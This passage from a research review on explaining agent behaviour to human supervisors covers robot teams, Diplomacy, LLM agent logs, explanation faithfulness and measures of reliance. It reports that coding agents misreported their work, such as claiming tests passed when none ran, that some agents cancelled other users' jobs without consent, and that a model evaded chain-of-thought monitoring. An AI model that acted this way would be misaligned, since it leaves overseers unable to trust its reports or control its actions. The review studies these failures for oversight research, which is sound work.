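The program answers questions by looking at where a task sits in the graph. Suppose the operator asks, "When do Robots 1 and 2 do C?" A lies on a route to C, so it came earlier, and D lies on a route from C, so it came later. No route connects B and C. The program therefore marks "B completed" as uncertain, and treats it as true in the calculation so as not to miss a real dependency. It then finds the minimal formula and fills in the sentences, as in the single-robot method:

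"For Robots 1 and 2 to complete C, both must take part and A must be completed. B may need to be completed."

To answer "What follows C?", the program lists the tasks directly after C as certain and those with no known order as possible. Its answer is that the robots complete D and may also complete B.

Telling the operator that a task "may" need to be completed can be misleading. Suppose Robot 1 has cleared the path, Robot 3 is still working on task B in the garage, and the operator asks why nobody is lifting the beam. The program compares this situation with the successful one, in which it counted B as completed, and finds that B is the only difference. It answers that B may need to be completed. B has nothing to do with the beam, and the real cause could be that Robot 2 has a flat battery, but the operator now has a reason to go and help Robot 3. If B had been shutting off the gas main,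 the task sequences would have looked identical, but the same answer could have been very useful.

"Must" is also stronger than the evidence supports. Perhaps the beam was out of reach until Robot 1 cleared the path, or perhaps the path was just nearer. One mission can't show which. Simulating many missions helps only if the robots sometimes do the tasks in the other order, which they never will under a policy that always starts with A. So "A must be completed" is a good prediction of what the robots will do if left alone, but a much weaker guide to what would happen if the operator changed the order.

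The proportion of conditions marked "may" depends on how tightly the robots work together. For nine search-and-rescue robots with seven tasks, the answers to "when" questions contained 9 certain conditions and 2 uncertain ones. For four warehouse robots with 19 tasks, they contained 153 conditions, all uncertain. An operator can't do anything with 153 conditions that may or may not matter. The baseline was still worse, because it listed 267 conditions for the same warehouse and presented them all as certain.

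### How people did with the summaries and answers

Boggess and colleagues had no existing method for decentralised teams to compare with theirs, so they adapted single-agent methods as baselines. The baseline for summaries draws a separate graph for each robot and puts the graphs side by side. For nine search-and-rescue robots, these graphs had 534 nodes in total, compared with 8 in the Hasse diagram.

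This comparison favors the diagram, which covers one mission while the baseline covers 100. Those 100 missions produced 100 different diagrams. Boggess and colleagues suggest showing the most frequent one, but no diagram is most frequent if each occurs once. They point out that the diagrams fall into only six types by number of arrows. This doesn't help an operator much, since two diagrams with the same number of arrows can assign the tasks to entirely different robots.

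Twenty people, with an average age of about 23, tested the summaries. Boggess and colleagues showed them the three most frequent plans, replacing each diagram with a table of who does which task and a list of ordering rules. Participants answered questions such as whether one task must always come before another. They got 4.25 of 6 right with these summaries and 3.1 with the baseline. As in 2022, their ratings of the two barely differed, with a significant gain only for completeness.

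Another 21 people tested the answers to questions, and did better with them on all three question types. The effect sizes (the average gain divided by how much the gain varied between people) were 2.16 for "when" questions, 2.96 for "why not" and 2.69 for "what". Researchers usually call 0.8 large. Participants also rated the new answers higher on all seven scales, and didn't take longer to respond.

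The questions probably explain much of the size of these effects. One asked participants to select every task that *could* come next. The new answers listed both certain and possible tasks, while the baseline listed only tasks it presented as certain. Participants who saw only the baseline couldn't be expected to work out the others.

Boggess and colleagues motivate their work with an operator in the field who uses the answers to prioritise urgent tasks. Their three studies didn't test this use. They were surveys in which people predicted what robots would do, with no live team to control and no other demands on their attention. The researchers adapted the baselines from methods that others had designed for single agents. The results are good evidence that people need information about the team to answer questions about it, but they don't show that an operator with four robots would intervene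 at better moments.

### When the agents have different interests

The robots at the house share the goal of getting the man out. In a mixed-motive game, by contrast, players have reasons both to cooperate and to compete, so an explanation of a move also has to cover whom the move helps and harms. In *Explaining Decisions of Agents in Mixed-Motive Games* (2024), Orner, Maksimov and colleagues worked with Diplomacy, a board game in which seven European powers compete for territory and all move at once. In the version they used, players can't send messages, so moves are also their only way to show friendliness or hostility.

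They explain a move in three ways:

- *Expected results.* The program fixes the move, simulates the next turn many times with the other players following their own policies, and averages how well each player does.
- *Probable replies.* From similar simulations, it reports the most common move of each other player.
- *Shared interests.* It simulates play without fixing any move and calculates the correlation between the results of each pair of players. If Italy tends to do badly whenever Austria does well, the correlation is negative and the two are rivals.

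For example, Austria helps Turkey keep Italy out of Constantinople and attacks Venice at the same time. The correlations show that Italy is an opponent, and the expected results show that the move signals hostility to Italy and friendliness to Turkey. An account that covered only Austria's own gains would leave out why it helps Turkey.

The correlations seem reasonable. Two human players identified friends and enemies on 30 boards, and the program's rankings matched theirs with scores of 0.66 to 0.81, while random rankings scored 0.55 to 0.58. The two players agreed with each other about as well.

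In the user study, 23 Diplomacy players said how willing they were to make each of two moves, before and after seeing an explanation. When the explanation combined all three kinds of information, 65% became more willing to make the move with the higher expected result, and nobody became less willing. Afterwards, 41% gave a higher rating for how well they understood a move's effects on friends and enemies.

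A second study used three language-model agents that exchanged private messages to avoid taking the blame for a robbery. Of the 33 participants, 73% moved towards the message that the program rated higher. The researchers had recruited 38 people but excluded the five who said they didn't understand the explanations, which is a questionable choice in a study of whether explanations are useful.

The larger problem is that the same kind of simulation is used both to judge which move is better and to explain why. The study therefore shows that people follow the explanations, but not that they play better. No participant saw an explanation based on bad estimates, which might well have been persuasive too. Orner and colleagues found this risk of bad estimates in the robbery game. To find the agents' probable messages, they had the language models always choose the most likely next word, which sometimes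 led to outcomes that were improbable when the models ran normally.

The method also needs the other players' policies, or good guesses at them. A game designer has these, but a company usually doesn't when its purchasing agent is bargaining with someone else's sales agent.

### Teams of language-model agents

Suppose a programmer has two agents working on the payment program. One runs the tests and reports that they all pass. The other then changes the time-out in the shared configuration file, and one of the tests would now fail. The first agent's report was true at the time, and the second agent did what it intended to do. The mistake lies in the order of the two events, so neither agent's log shows it.

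Developers of such teams already have this problem. For *DiLLS*, Sheng, Lin and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight of them and describe logs that often run to hundreds of exchanges. One developer said that it may not be meaningful to look at an agent's behaviour in isolation, because a later action can make up for an earlier failure. Another had to work out by hand whether the agents had carried out their plans, because the logs didn't record it.

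DiLLS organises a multi-agent run into three layers. The top layer covers the overall plan and how far the team carried it out, the middle layer covers the actions within the plan and their outcomes, and the bottom layer holds the log entries for each operation. Twelve developers found more errors, with less mental effort, using DiLLS than using the bottom layer alone. However, they were diagnosing finished runs, and the method is for centralised teams, in which one agent directs the others.

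People who have only a linear log also tend to build something like a Hasse diagram for themselves. *Atlas* (2026) reports that researchers studying long agent runs drew their own dependency and task graphs. Programs can now build similar graphs. The survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) describes AgentTrace, a system that recovers a graph from a team's logs, with connections for the order of steps, for messages, and for data that passes between agents. The programmer needs the data connections, because they would link the test result to the version of the configuration file that the first agent had used.

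Some evidence suggests that graphs of what influenced what during a run help to find mistakes. Bakish, Dudai and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, made such graphs from the logs of failed runs and found that language models then located the critical error more often. The graphs were tested on models, so human operators might benefit less or more.

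This field's definition of an error is also hard to use during a run. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) defines the root cause as the earliest agent step that, if corrected, would have turned failure into success. This definition applies to runs that have failed, but an operator deciding whether to stop an agent doesn't yet know whether the run will fail.

Merging records at shared events therefore carries over quite well to language-model teams, but the method of Boggess and colleagues also relies on two features that these teams lack. Its robots choose from a fixed list of tasks, and a reward signal marks each completion. Language-model agents make up tasks as they go, and the only sign that a task is complete may be an agent's claim that it is. If the claim is false, the graph will contain a task that was never completed, and other tasks will appear to depend on it.

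Teams of agents also vary from run to run. *InconLens* (2026) describes a tool for comparing repeated runs of the same team to find out how differences in coordination lead to different results. The developers consulted on its design wanted to see a summary of outcomes across all the runs first. An operator with 100 different diagrams to look at would want the same.

Some failures are visible only when looking at the whole team. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) gave each of 4 to 16 researchers an agent that submitted jobs to a shared overnight computing budget too small for all of them. Agents running Claude Opus 5 that could message one another achieved 30% of the best possible value, while a single agent that served everybody achieved 64%.

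As the teams grew from four to sixteen agents, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. An agent that holds back could give a sensible reason, for example that the budget is tight and other jobs look more urgent. The operator would see the problem only after noticing that nearly all the others were holding back too. Agents running some other models had the opposite fault, and cancelled or cut back other users' jobs without consent several times per run.

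Paliskara and colleagues improved results at every team size by adding a lead agent with no jobs of its own. A lead might also make the team easier to explain, because the reasons for its priorities would be in one place. But the lead can be wrong about what the others are doing, so its account would need checking against theirs.

As agents exchange more messages and files, an operator soon can't read them all. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers an incident in which about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. At that scale, another program has to choose what to show the operator while the agents are still working. A graph that grows as messages arrive seems a promising way to present this information. It should also mark which connections come from files and tool outputs, and which rest only on what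 an agent wrote.

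## Whether the explanation is true of the agent

An agent's explanation can be false about the agent in a way no operator would notice from reading it. For example, suppose there is gas at the door, and Robot 3 reports that it halted because of the gas when it actually halted because of a shadow. It will stay where it is after the gas clears.

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reports what in fact produced the agent's behaviour. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate it from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes a definition that also separates it from being right about the task. Robot 3 could give any of these reports:

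| Robot 3's report | What made it halt | What is really there | Faithful? | True of the world? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Gas above limit" | The gas reading | Gas | Yes | Yes |
| "Hole ahead" | A shadow that it took for a hole | No hole | Yes | No |
| "Gas above limit" | A shadow that it took for a hole | Gas and a shadow | No | Yes |
| "Gas above limit" | A shadow that it took for a hole | Only a shadow | No | No |

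All four are plausible. The second is an honest mistake, and it shows the operator where to look. The third is harder to deal with because an operator who checks the gas sensor will find that the report is right.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people can't judge faithfulness by reading an explanation, since anyone who understood the model wouldn't need one. They also think strict faithfulness is probably unattainable, because an explanation simplifies the process it describes. They prefer to ask whether a method is faithful enough for a particular task or kind of input. For example, Robot 3's reports might be dependable about gas but poor about terrain, and that would be useful for the operator to know.

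### What ties an explanation to the behaviour

A planner's explanation can be the most closely tied to how the agent chose its action. When Robot 3's planner compares three routes and reports that the rear door was quickest, it reports the same figures it used to choose the route. The explanation can still be wrong. A braking reflex may stop the robot for a reason that the planner never handled, or the person who wrote the sentence templates may have described a rule badly. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until someone tests it. Researchers treated attention weights, which show how strongly a network draws on each word, as readable reasons for its output until later experiments cast doubt on that interpretation.

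Policy formulas and intention graphs are models fitted to behaviour, so their only link to the agent is their agreement with the record of its behaviour. The usual measure is fidelity, the share of the agent's decisions that the fitted model reproduces. A rule that matches 96 of 100 halts has a fidelity of 0.96. Treating fidelity as evidence of the agent's reasons assumes that two systems that make the same decisions also reason the same way. Jacovi and Goldberg found that much of the research relies on this assumption, which they do not endorse. The spare robot with a different network is a counterexample. High fidelity is therefore a good basis for predicting what the robot will do in similar cases, but only weak evidence of why it stopped.

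When the language model that acts also writes the explanation, its design guarantees no such tie, because it generates a reason in the same way as any other text. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that the way developers train these models favours plausible explanations over faithful ones. It mentions one repair, in which the model writes its reasoning as symbolic steps and a conventional solver computes the answer from them, so that the answer does follow from the steps. *Lie to Me* (2026) points out that this works only where someone can translate the reasoning into symbols. It might suit an agent that matches invoices to payments, but probably not one that has to guess which file contains a fault.

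### Whether the stated reasoning drove the answer

Many language models write out a chain of thought, a passage of reasoning, before they answer or act. Nobody can observe the decision itself, so, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes, researchers have to rely on indirect tests, which may capture different aspects of faithfulness. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) sets out three conditions, here applied to the agent that raised the time-out in the shared configuration file:

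- *Sufficiency.* The reasoning determines the answer. Someone who read only the reasoning could work out that the agent would raise the time-out.
- *Completeness.* The reasoning contains everything in the prompt that affected the answer. If a comment in the file recommended 30 seconds and the agent followed it without mentioning it, the reasoning is incomplete.
- *Necessity.* Changing the reasoning changes the answer. If researchers replace "the test times out" with "the test lacks a currency code" and the agent raises the time-out anyway, the reasoning was a rationalisation.

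The best-known experiments test completeness by adding a hint to a question. In April 2025, Anthropic's researchers looked at cases in which a hint had changed a model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), a Brazilian news report. When the researchers rewarded models for wrong answers that followed the hints, the models often made up false justifications.

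These figures may exaggerate the problem. Exame also describes a July 2026 paper in which Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava showed that a hint can shape the written steps even when the steps don't mention it. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test counted as faithful by other measures. An operator would still want to know about the hint, because an agent that follows a comment in a file without saying so could follow a bad one next time.

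Another test changes a factor that the model did mention. *It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) describes changing the factor given as decisive in the model's reasoning and checking whether its behaviour changes as the reasoning implied. If Robot 3 reports that it stopped because of a gas reading, it should go in when the reading is normal and everything else is the same. Johnson's Debrief did much the same in 1994 by rerunning a simulated pilot's decisions. The test is easy to run on a coding task, which can be repeated on a copy of the files, but not on a robot's work at a collapsed building, where the same conditions can't be recreated.

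Stated reasoning seems most trustworthy when the model can't do the task without it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful in such cases, and that models sometimes keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) also links the causal role of reasoning to task difficulty. This is awkward for supervisors because the reasons given for routine steps deserve the least confidence, and more steps become routine as models improve.

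### Reasoning that reveals less

Monitorability is related to faithfulness but separate from it. OpenAI defines it as how well one can identify particular aspects of a model's actions, such as whether they will cause harm. Reasoning can omit much of what influenced an agent and still reveal that it is about to delete the wrong files. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) argues that each property needs its own evidence.

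*Chain of Thought Monitorability*, by Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (July 2025), described reading a model's reasoning for signs of misbehaviour as a new and possibly fragile opportunity. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* still presented the models' poor control over their reasoning as reassuring.

OpenAI's *Safety overview*, published six months later, on 3 September 2026, with GPT-6 Astra, states that the model is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model card, which calls the decrease "substantial". When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes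 the system card as saying that OpenAI also ran tests in which it did nothing to influence what the model revealed.

OpenAI stresses that most of the evidence of evasion comes from tests in which it asked the model to be evasive, and that Astra is better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. That is encouraging, but if the monitors rely partly on the model's reasoning, a model could also receive fewer flags because its reasoning reveals less. OpenAI concludes that auditors need techniques that go beyond the chain of thought.

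The trend will probably continue. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) studied how well models perform without written reasoning and how well they can control that reasoning, as two proxies for monitorability. Better base models and some architecture changes improved performance without written reasoning, while reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase control over it. OpenAI calls these measures imperfect but expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

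### Credit, blame and compromise

Agents also describe their part in joint decisions. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (Okada, Garg and colleagues, 2026) paired 800 language-model agents in a foraging game that 764 people had already played. Each player chose one of nine numbered locations, with higher numbers offering a larger reward but a greater risk of attack by a predator. The pair then foraged at the midpoint of their choices and shared the result. After each round, each player divided the credit or blame between themselves and their partner.

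Like people, the agents moved towards their partners' choices and claimed slightly more credit for successes than blame for failures. People who gave more weight to their partner's outcome when choosing tended to show less of this self-serving bias, with a correlation of −0.25. Among agents the correlation was −0.15, and it shrank to an insignificant −0.04 once the researchers allowed for the distance between the partners' choices. How an agent assigned responsibility was therefore almost no guide to how it had compromised. Okada and colleagues caution against relying on such self-reports for oversight.

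The caution is sensible, but the evidence for it is modest. The link was weak even among people, and dividing blame is different from explaining a choice. All the agents ran on one older model, Llama-3.3-70B, with instructions that gave them different attitudes to risk. Their ratings weren't random either, since they rated themselves more responsible when they had chosen the riskier location, much as people do.

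### Abandoned plans and the reports that follow

It is easier to check what an agent did than why it did it. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) analysed 5,851 sessions, with 355,942 tool calls, in which developers used coding agents on their own projects. They compared the agent's stated plan, its final report and the log of its tool calls. The agent writes the plan and the report, and the surrounding software records the log. To do this, they reduced each of the three to a sequence of action types, such as reading, writing and executing.

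Suppose the agent in the payment program plans to read the configuration file, edit it and run the tests. The log shows that it read two files and edited one. The agent reports, "Raised the time-out and ran the tests."

*Divergence* is the share of planned steps that do not appear in the log in the planned order. Two of the three planned steps do, so divergence is 1/3.

*Omission* is the share of logged actions that no claim in the report refers to. The report mentions the edit but neither of the reads, so omission is 2/3.

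*Repair* measures whether the report looks more like the plan than like the log:

Repair = LCS(R, P)/|R| − LCS(R, L)/|R|

R, P and L are the report, plan and log. LCS is the length of the longest sequence of actions that two of these share in the same order, and |R| is the number of actions in the report. The agent reported making an edit and running tests. Both actions are in the plan, but only the edit is in the log, so repair is 1 − 0.5, or 0.5.

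In the real sessions, agents abandoned 27.7% of their planned steps on average. This seems fairly harmless, since developers were no more likely to change the agent's code later if it had strayed further from its plan. The reports referred to only 9.4% of the actions. A language model given only a report reconstructed the log's action types with an average score of 0.20, where 1 is perfect.

Most of that omission occurs because the reports are much shorter than the sessions. The typical session had 59 actions and four claims, and the method lets each claim match at most one action, so such a report could cover 7% at best. A summary that listed all 59 actions would be too long. Omission was only 1.6 percentage points higher when developers later changed the agent's code, so a report that omits many actions is a weak warning sign.

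Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that reports resembled the plan more as the work departed from it, with a correlation of 0.55 between divergence and repair. Part of that correlation is built into the measures. When every planned step appears in the log in order, anything the report shares with the plan it also shares with the log, so repair can't be positive. They controlled for the lengths of the three sequences, but that doesn't remove this constraint. The drift towards the plan may well be real, but the correlation probably overstates it.

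The individual cases are more worrying. One agent wrote "All tests pass" when it had only searched the text of the test files without running any tests. Another reported that it had created a pull request, a proposal to merge its changes, but the log contained no command that would create one.

The researchers also had a language model judge claims that simple rules couldn't match to the log, and checked 99 of its verdicts by hand. The model had accepted 37 of the 63 claims that the human coder found unsupported, so the researchers rightly drew no conclusions from its estimate that 35% of claims were unsupported. This result is also a reason to be cautious about having one language model check another's report.

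### Tying claims to recorded actions

A good check on an explanation must be able to prove it wrong. Šekrst and Geld add that the check should use evidence that the explanation can't influence. A log of tool calls meets this requirement if the agent can't edit it. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest linking each claim about an action to the tool call that performed it. A claim about an outcome, such as "the bug is fixed", needs a link to the action that verified it, and an interface could show a warning beside any outcome claim without one.

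Someone still has to decide which of several hundred actions to check. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) test whether language models can do this. Their benchmark, AgentMonBench, has three parts with 100 examples each. They also built an evidence graph to help the models. A program cuts the code or trace into small pieces, records where each came from, and groups the pieces that belong to one activity, such as a user's request, the agent's actions and its reply. It then links related groups. The program uses no language model, so it can't make up a plausible story. The monitoring model reads the graph and identifies the decisions that a person should check.

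The scores below range from 0 to 1 and are averages over the eight models that Sun and colleagues tested. Each part has its own measure, so only scores in the same row are comparable.

| Part | What the monitor must find | Raw code or trace | Evidence graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpecGAP | Behaviour in the code that the task document leaves open, after the researchers deleted 484 requirements from the documents | 0.35 | 0.40 |
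| SilentSwap | The lines where code departs from its document although all existing tests pass, five per task | 0.41 | 0.56 |
| FeedbackTrace | The decision in a real session to which the user later objected, without seeing the objection | 0.42 | 0.47 |

The graph helps most with locating changed code and only a little with recognising the decision a user would dispute. Sun and colleagues examined the failures of three models on FeedbackTrace and found that, every time, the model had seen the relevant evidence but misjudged what mattered.

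False alarms are another problem. In a separate test on real sessions, GLM-5.3 had the fewest false alarms of the models. With the graph's help, it flagged 54% of the sessions that needed a check and 16% of those that didn't. Half of the test sessions needed a check. If only 5 in 100 did, the model would find about 3 of them and raise about 15 false alarms, and an operator would soon learn to ignore its warnings.

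Sun and colleagues also built the graph into Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and tried it on five research tasks. In one, the agent had to confirm that a connection to an outside service worked. Without the graph, it reported that the checks had passed. With the graph, it found that the checks had used a stored response instead of a live request, and it told the user. But they ran each task only once with the graph and once without, and the added software also told the agent to review its work, so the graph may not account for all of the difference. Nobody tested whether human overseers make better decisions with it.

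Even a perfect link to the log would show only what the agent did, not why. To check whether the agent edited the configuration file because a test depended on it, someone would have to remove that dependency and run the agent again.

### Wrong about the reason, right about the next move

An operator might argue that an explanation such as "Robot 3 stops for gas" is useful if it helps them predict the robot's next move, whatever happened inside the software. Researchers test whether explanations help with prediction by asking a person or a second model to predict an agent's answer to a related question, first without the agent's explanation and then with it. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that models' explanations of themselves improved these predictions for every model it evaluated. The models also seemed to have information about themselves that an outside observer lacked.

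*Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports less favourable results. Explanations from two ordinary models did not improve predictions across five predictor models. Training the models to explain themselves better helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the explanations were specific, confident and often wrong. The two results may differ because the tasks did. The method also has a flaw, because a predictor model can bypass the explanation, as the subtitle of *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) states.

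The reply is right about routine supervision, where the operator only needs to know whether to expect trouble. Jacovi and Goldberg give the extreme example of an invented system that highlights random content words when it is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would do better with the highlights than without them, even though the highlights have nothing to do with its reasoning.

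The reply fails when the operator acts on the stated cause. Suppose the operator sends someone to shut off the gas main so that Robot 3 can go in. If the shadow stopped the robot, that person has taken a risk for nothing. The reply also fails for the rare halt with an unusual cause.

When a supervisor is looking for misconduct, a convincing excuse from the agent is worse than no explanation. Exame reports a simulated security test by the UK AI Security Institute in which one OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, checked the records of another, GPT-6 Astra. The monitor missed 19% of the records that contained a violation when it had only the log of actions, and 51% when it could also read the full chain of thought. OpenAI's account doesn't give the number of records or explain why the monitor missed more with the reasoning, and the institute suspects that models from the same family share blind spots.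 In other experiments, reading the reasoning exposed problems that the actions alone had not. A supervisor who suspects an agent should therefore probably look at the log before reading the agent's reasons.

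## What it means for an explanation to help

Suppose Robot 3 explains its halt truthfully, in plain words and in good time. The explanation has still helped only if the operator now supervises better. Researchers look for this in at least seven ways, listed here roughly from the weakest evidence to the strongest:

| Outcome | Usual way to measure it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | Ask people whether they liked the explanation | The operator likes a clear sentence about gas that isn't there |
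| Felt trust | A questionnaire | Trust rises after a wrong explanation too |
| Correct answers about the agent | A quiz, for example on what it will do next | The operator knows the gas rule but not that a shadow caused this halt |
| Situation awareness | Pause a simulation, hide the screens and ask what is happening and what comes next | The operator knows where every robot is and still makes the wrong choice |
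| Correct acceptance and refusal | Count the right and wrong recommendations that people accept | The decision is right but comes too late |
| Time and workload | A clock and a questionnaire | The operator is quick because they have stopped checking |
| Result of the joint task | Survivors found, faults repaired, damage done | A lucky mission looks like good supervision |

Time and workload don't quite fit this order. Reducing either one counts as help only if the decisions are at least as good as before. The result of the joint task is the ultimate goal, but it depends on many things besides the explanation, such as where the survivors are. A good experiment therefore also measures some of the earlier outcomes, to find out why the result changed.

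### How the measures come apart

Trust is an attitude, so it can differ from reliance, which is behaviour. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, point out that people may have to rely on a system they distrust, or may trust one highly because it tends to agree with them. The paper reviews 22 experiments on appropriate reliance, which means accepting AI advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Most of the experiments also collected ratings, such as confidence or mental demand, but Raees and Papangelis conclude that such ratings don't show whether people rely on the right advice.

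People's satisfaction with an explanation is no better a guide to whether it helps them. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, had people judge whether beer reviews were positive or negative with help from an AI system. Among participants who saw explanations written by a person, 53% found them useful, compared with 38% of those who saw explanations generated by software. The first group's judgments were not significantly more accurate.

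An operator who can answer questions about an agent correctly may not make better decisions. For example, an operator could correctly answer every quiz question about when Robot 3 halts, then fail to apply the rule while steering Robot 1. As the users of Sidecar showed, higher mental demand can be a good sign if it comes from paying attention to the agent.

### Counting right and wrong acceptances

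The hit rate, H, is the share of right recommendations that the operator accepts. F is the share of wrong recommendations that the operator accepts, and the correct rejection rate, 1 − F, is the share of wrong recommendations that the operator refuses. When Robot 3 halts, it is in effect recommending that the operator leave it there. If it halted for real gas and the operator leaves it there, that is a hit. If it halted for a shadow and the operator drives it on, that is a correct rejection.

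Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people tell a faint signal from noise, turns H and F into two other numbers:

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

The function z is the inverse of the normal distribution function. It converts a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(0.5) is 0, z(0.8) is about 0.84 and z(0.4) is about −0.25.

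Signal detection theory assumes that each recommendation gives the operator an impression of how sound it is. The impressions from right recommendations form one bell curve, and those from wrong recommendations form another of the same width, centred lower. Sensitivity, d', is the distance between the two curves. It is 0 for an operator who accepts right and wrong recommendations equally often. The operator accepts any recommendation that seems sound enough to pass a threshold, and the bias, c, gives the position of that threshold. The operator leans towards accepting if c is negative and towards refusing if it is positive.

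Say an operator receives 100 recommendations, of which 75 are right and 25 are wrong. Without explanations, the operator accepts 80% of the right ones and refuses 60% of the wrong ones. With explanations, the hit rate rises to 90% and the correct rejection rate stays at 60%. The table adds two other operators for comparison. In the last column, an operator loses 10 points for accepting a wrong recommendation and 1 point for refusing a right one.

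| Operator | Right advice accepted (of 75) | Wrong advice accepted (of 25) | Accuracy | d' | c | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 60 | 10 | 75% | 1.09 | −0.29 | 115 |
| With explanations | 67.5 | 10 | 82.5% | 1.53 | −0.51 | 107.5 |
| More willing to accept, but no better at telling right from wrong | 67.5 | 14.4 | 78% | 1.09 | −0.73 | 151 |
| Accepts everything | 75 | 25 | 75% | – | – | 250 |

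The operator here accepts 10 wrong recommendations with or without explanations, even though explanations raise both accuracy and d', which most papers would report as a success. Under the theory, the operator has become better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones but has also lowered the threshold for accepting them, and the two changes cancel out for wrong recommendations. With the old threshold and the new d', the operator would have accepted only about 8 of them. The total number of errors falls by 30%, from 25 to 17.5, but the cost falls by less than 7%, because the errors that disappear are all rejections of correct recommendations, which cost less than acceptances of wrong ones.

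An operator's accuracy can rise without their understanding improving. The operator in the third row is more accurate only because they accept more recommendations and most of the advice is right, but their cost rises by almost a third. An operator who accepts everything is as accurate as one who considers each recommendation without an explanation. An experiment that reports only accuracy therefore can't show whether the explanations helped people catch mistakes.

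The count of wrong acceptances also needs a fairly large sample. If an operator's true rate of accepting wrong advice is 40%, chance alone will usually put the count for 25 wrong recommendations anywhere between 5 and 15, so a researcher could easily miss a real change in the number that matters most. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that written explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, with no measurable reduction in how often people overrode wrong advice. This result is encouraging but calls for caution, because a reduction too small to measure could still do harm.

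### Bias in real experiments

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, show that a threshold can shift without a change in accuracy. They asked 290 people whether sets of 16 words contained a particular theme. Some participants had no AI help, some got recommendations that were right 70% of the time, and some got tools for exploring the evidence without a recommendation. Neither accuracy nor d' differed significantly between the groups, but the people who got recommendations needed less evidence before they reported a theme. Their threshold shifted by 0.19 with a recommendation alone and by 0.34 when the recommendation came with an explanation and signs of uncertainty. Participants who knew more about the task had a higher d', but their thresholds were no different.

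A "hit" in this experiment meant finding a theme that was there, so c measured how readily people reported a theme, not how readily they accepted advice. The participants started out very cautious, and making them less cautious isn't obviously harmful. The experiment shows that advice can change how much evidence people require, but not that they became too trusting.

People can also be too reluctant to take advice. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting faked videos. When the AI system disagreed with a person's first judgement, people switched to its answer 34% of the time if it was right and 20% of the time if it was wrong. These rates give a d' of about 0.43 and a c of about +0.63, so people were poor at telling good advice from bad and tended to reject both. Explanations produced no clear overall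 change in d' or c.

These figures can't be compared directly with the invented case, because they leave out every decision on which the person and the AI system agreed from the start. Leaving those out makes sense because, if the operator had already decided to leave Robot 3 alone, accepting advice to do so is no evidence that the explanation had any effect. Raees and Papangelis found both ways of counting among the 22 experiments. Ten looked only at the final decision, and ten looked at whether people gave up a wrong judgement for right advice or kept a right judgement against wrong advice. The other two studied how far the technology dominated people's decisions, for better or worse.

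### Better than either alone

A person and an AI system achieve complementary performance when together they do better than either would alone. This standard is hard to meet. Bansal and colleagues found that in nearly all earlier studies where explanations had improved people's decisions, the AI system would have done better by itself. In one study, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time on their own and 75% with the system's help, but the system alone was right 87% of the time.

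Bansal and colleagues chose AI systems that were about as accurate as people. Their 1,626 participants worked on beer reviews, book reviews and logic questions from a law school admission test. Some saw only the system's recommendation and its confidence. Others also got an explanation, such as highlighted words in the review.

On beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the system alone 84%. Together they reached 89% with the system's confidence figure alone and 88% with highlights that explained its answer. On every task, each combination of person and system did better than either alone, but no type of explanation added a significant gain over the confidence figure.

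On the beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the system's answer tended to make people more accurate when the system was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so the effects roughly cancelled out. Book reviews were an exception, perhaps because most people could see the system's mistakes for themselves.

The researchers also tried an adaptive version, which presented the case for a second answer whenever the system's confidence was low. People then agreed with the system less often in doubtful cases, as intended, but their overall accuracy didn't improve significantly. They still had to find the right answer themselves. Likewise, an operator who learns to doubt Robot 3 about the hole in the ground still needs another way to find out what is there.

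*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) supports the same conclusion with much more evidence, combining the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It reports effects as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in standard deviations. People with AI help did better than people alone (g = 0.64), although the researchers found signs that journals had favoured such results. The combination did worse than whichever partner was better alone (g = −0.23).

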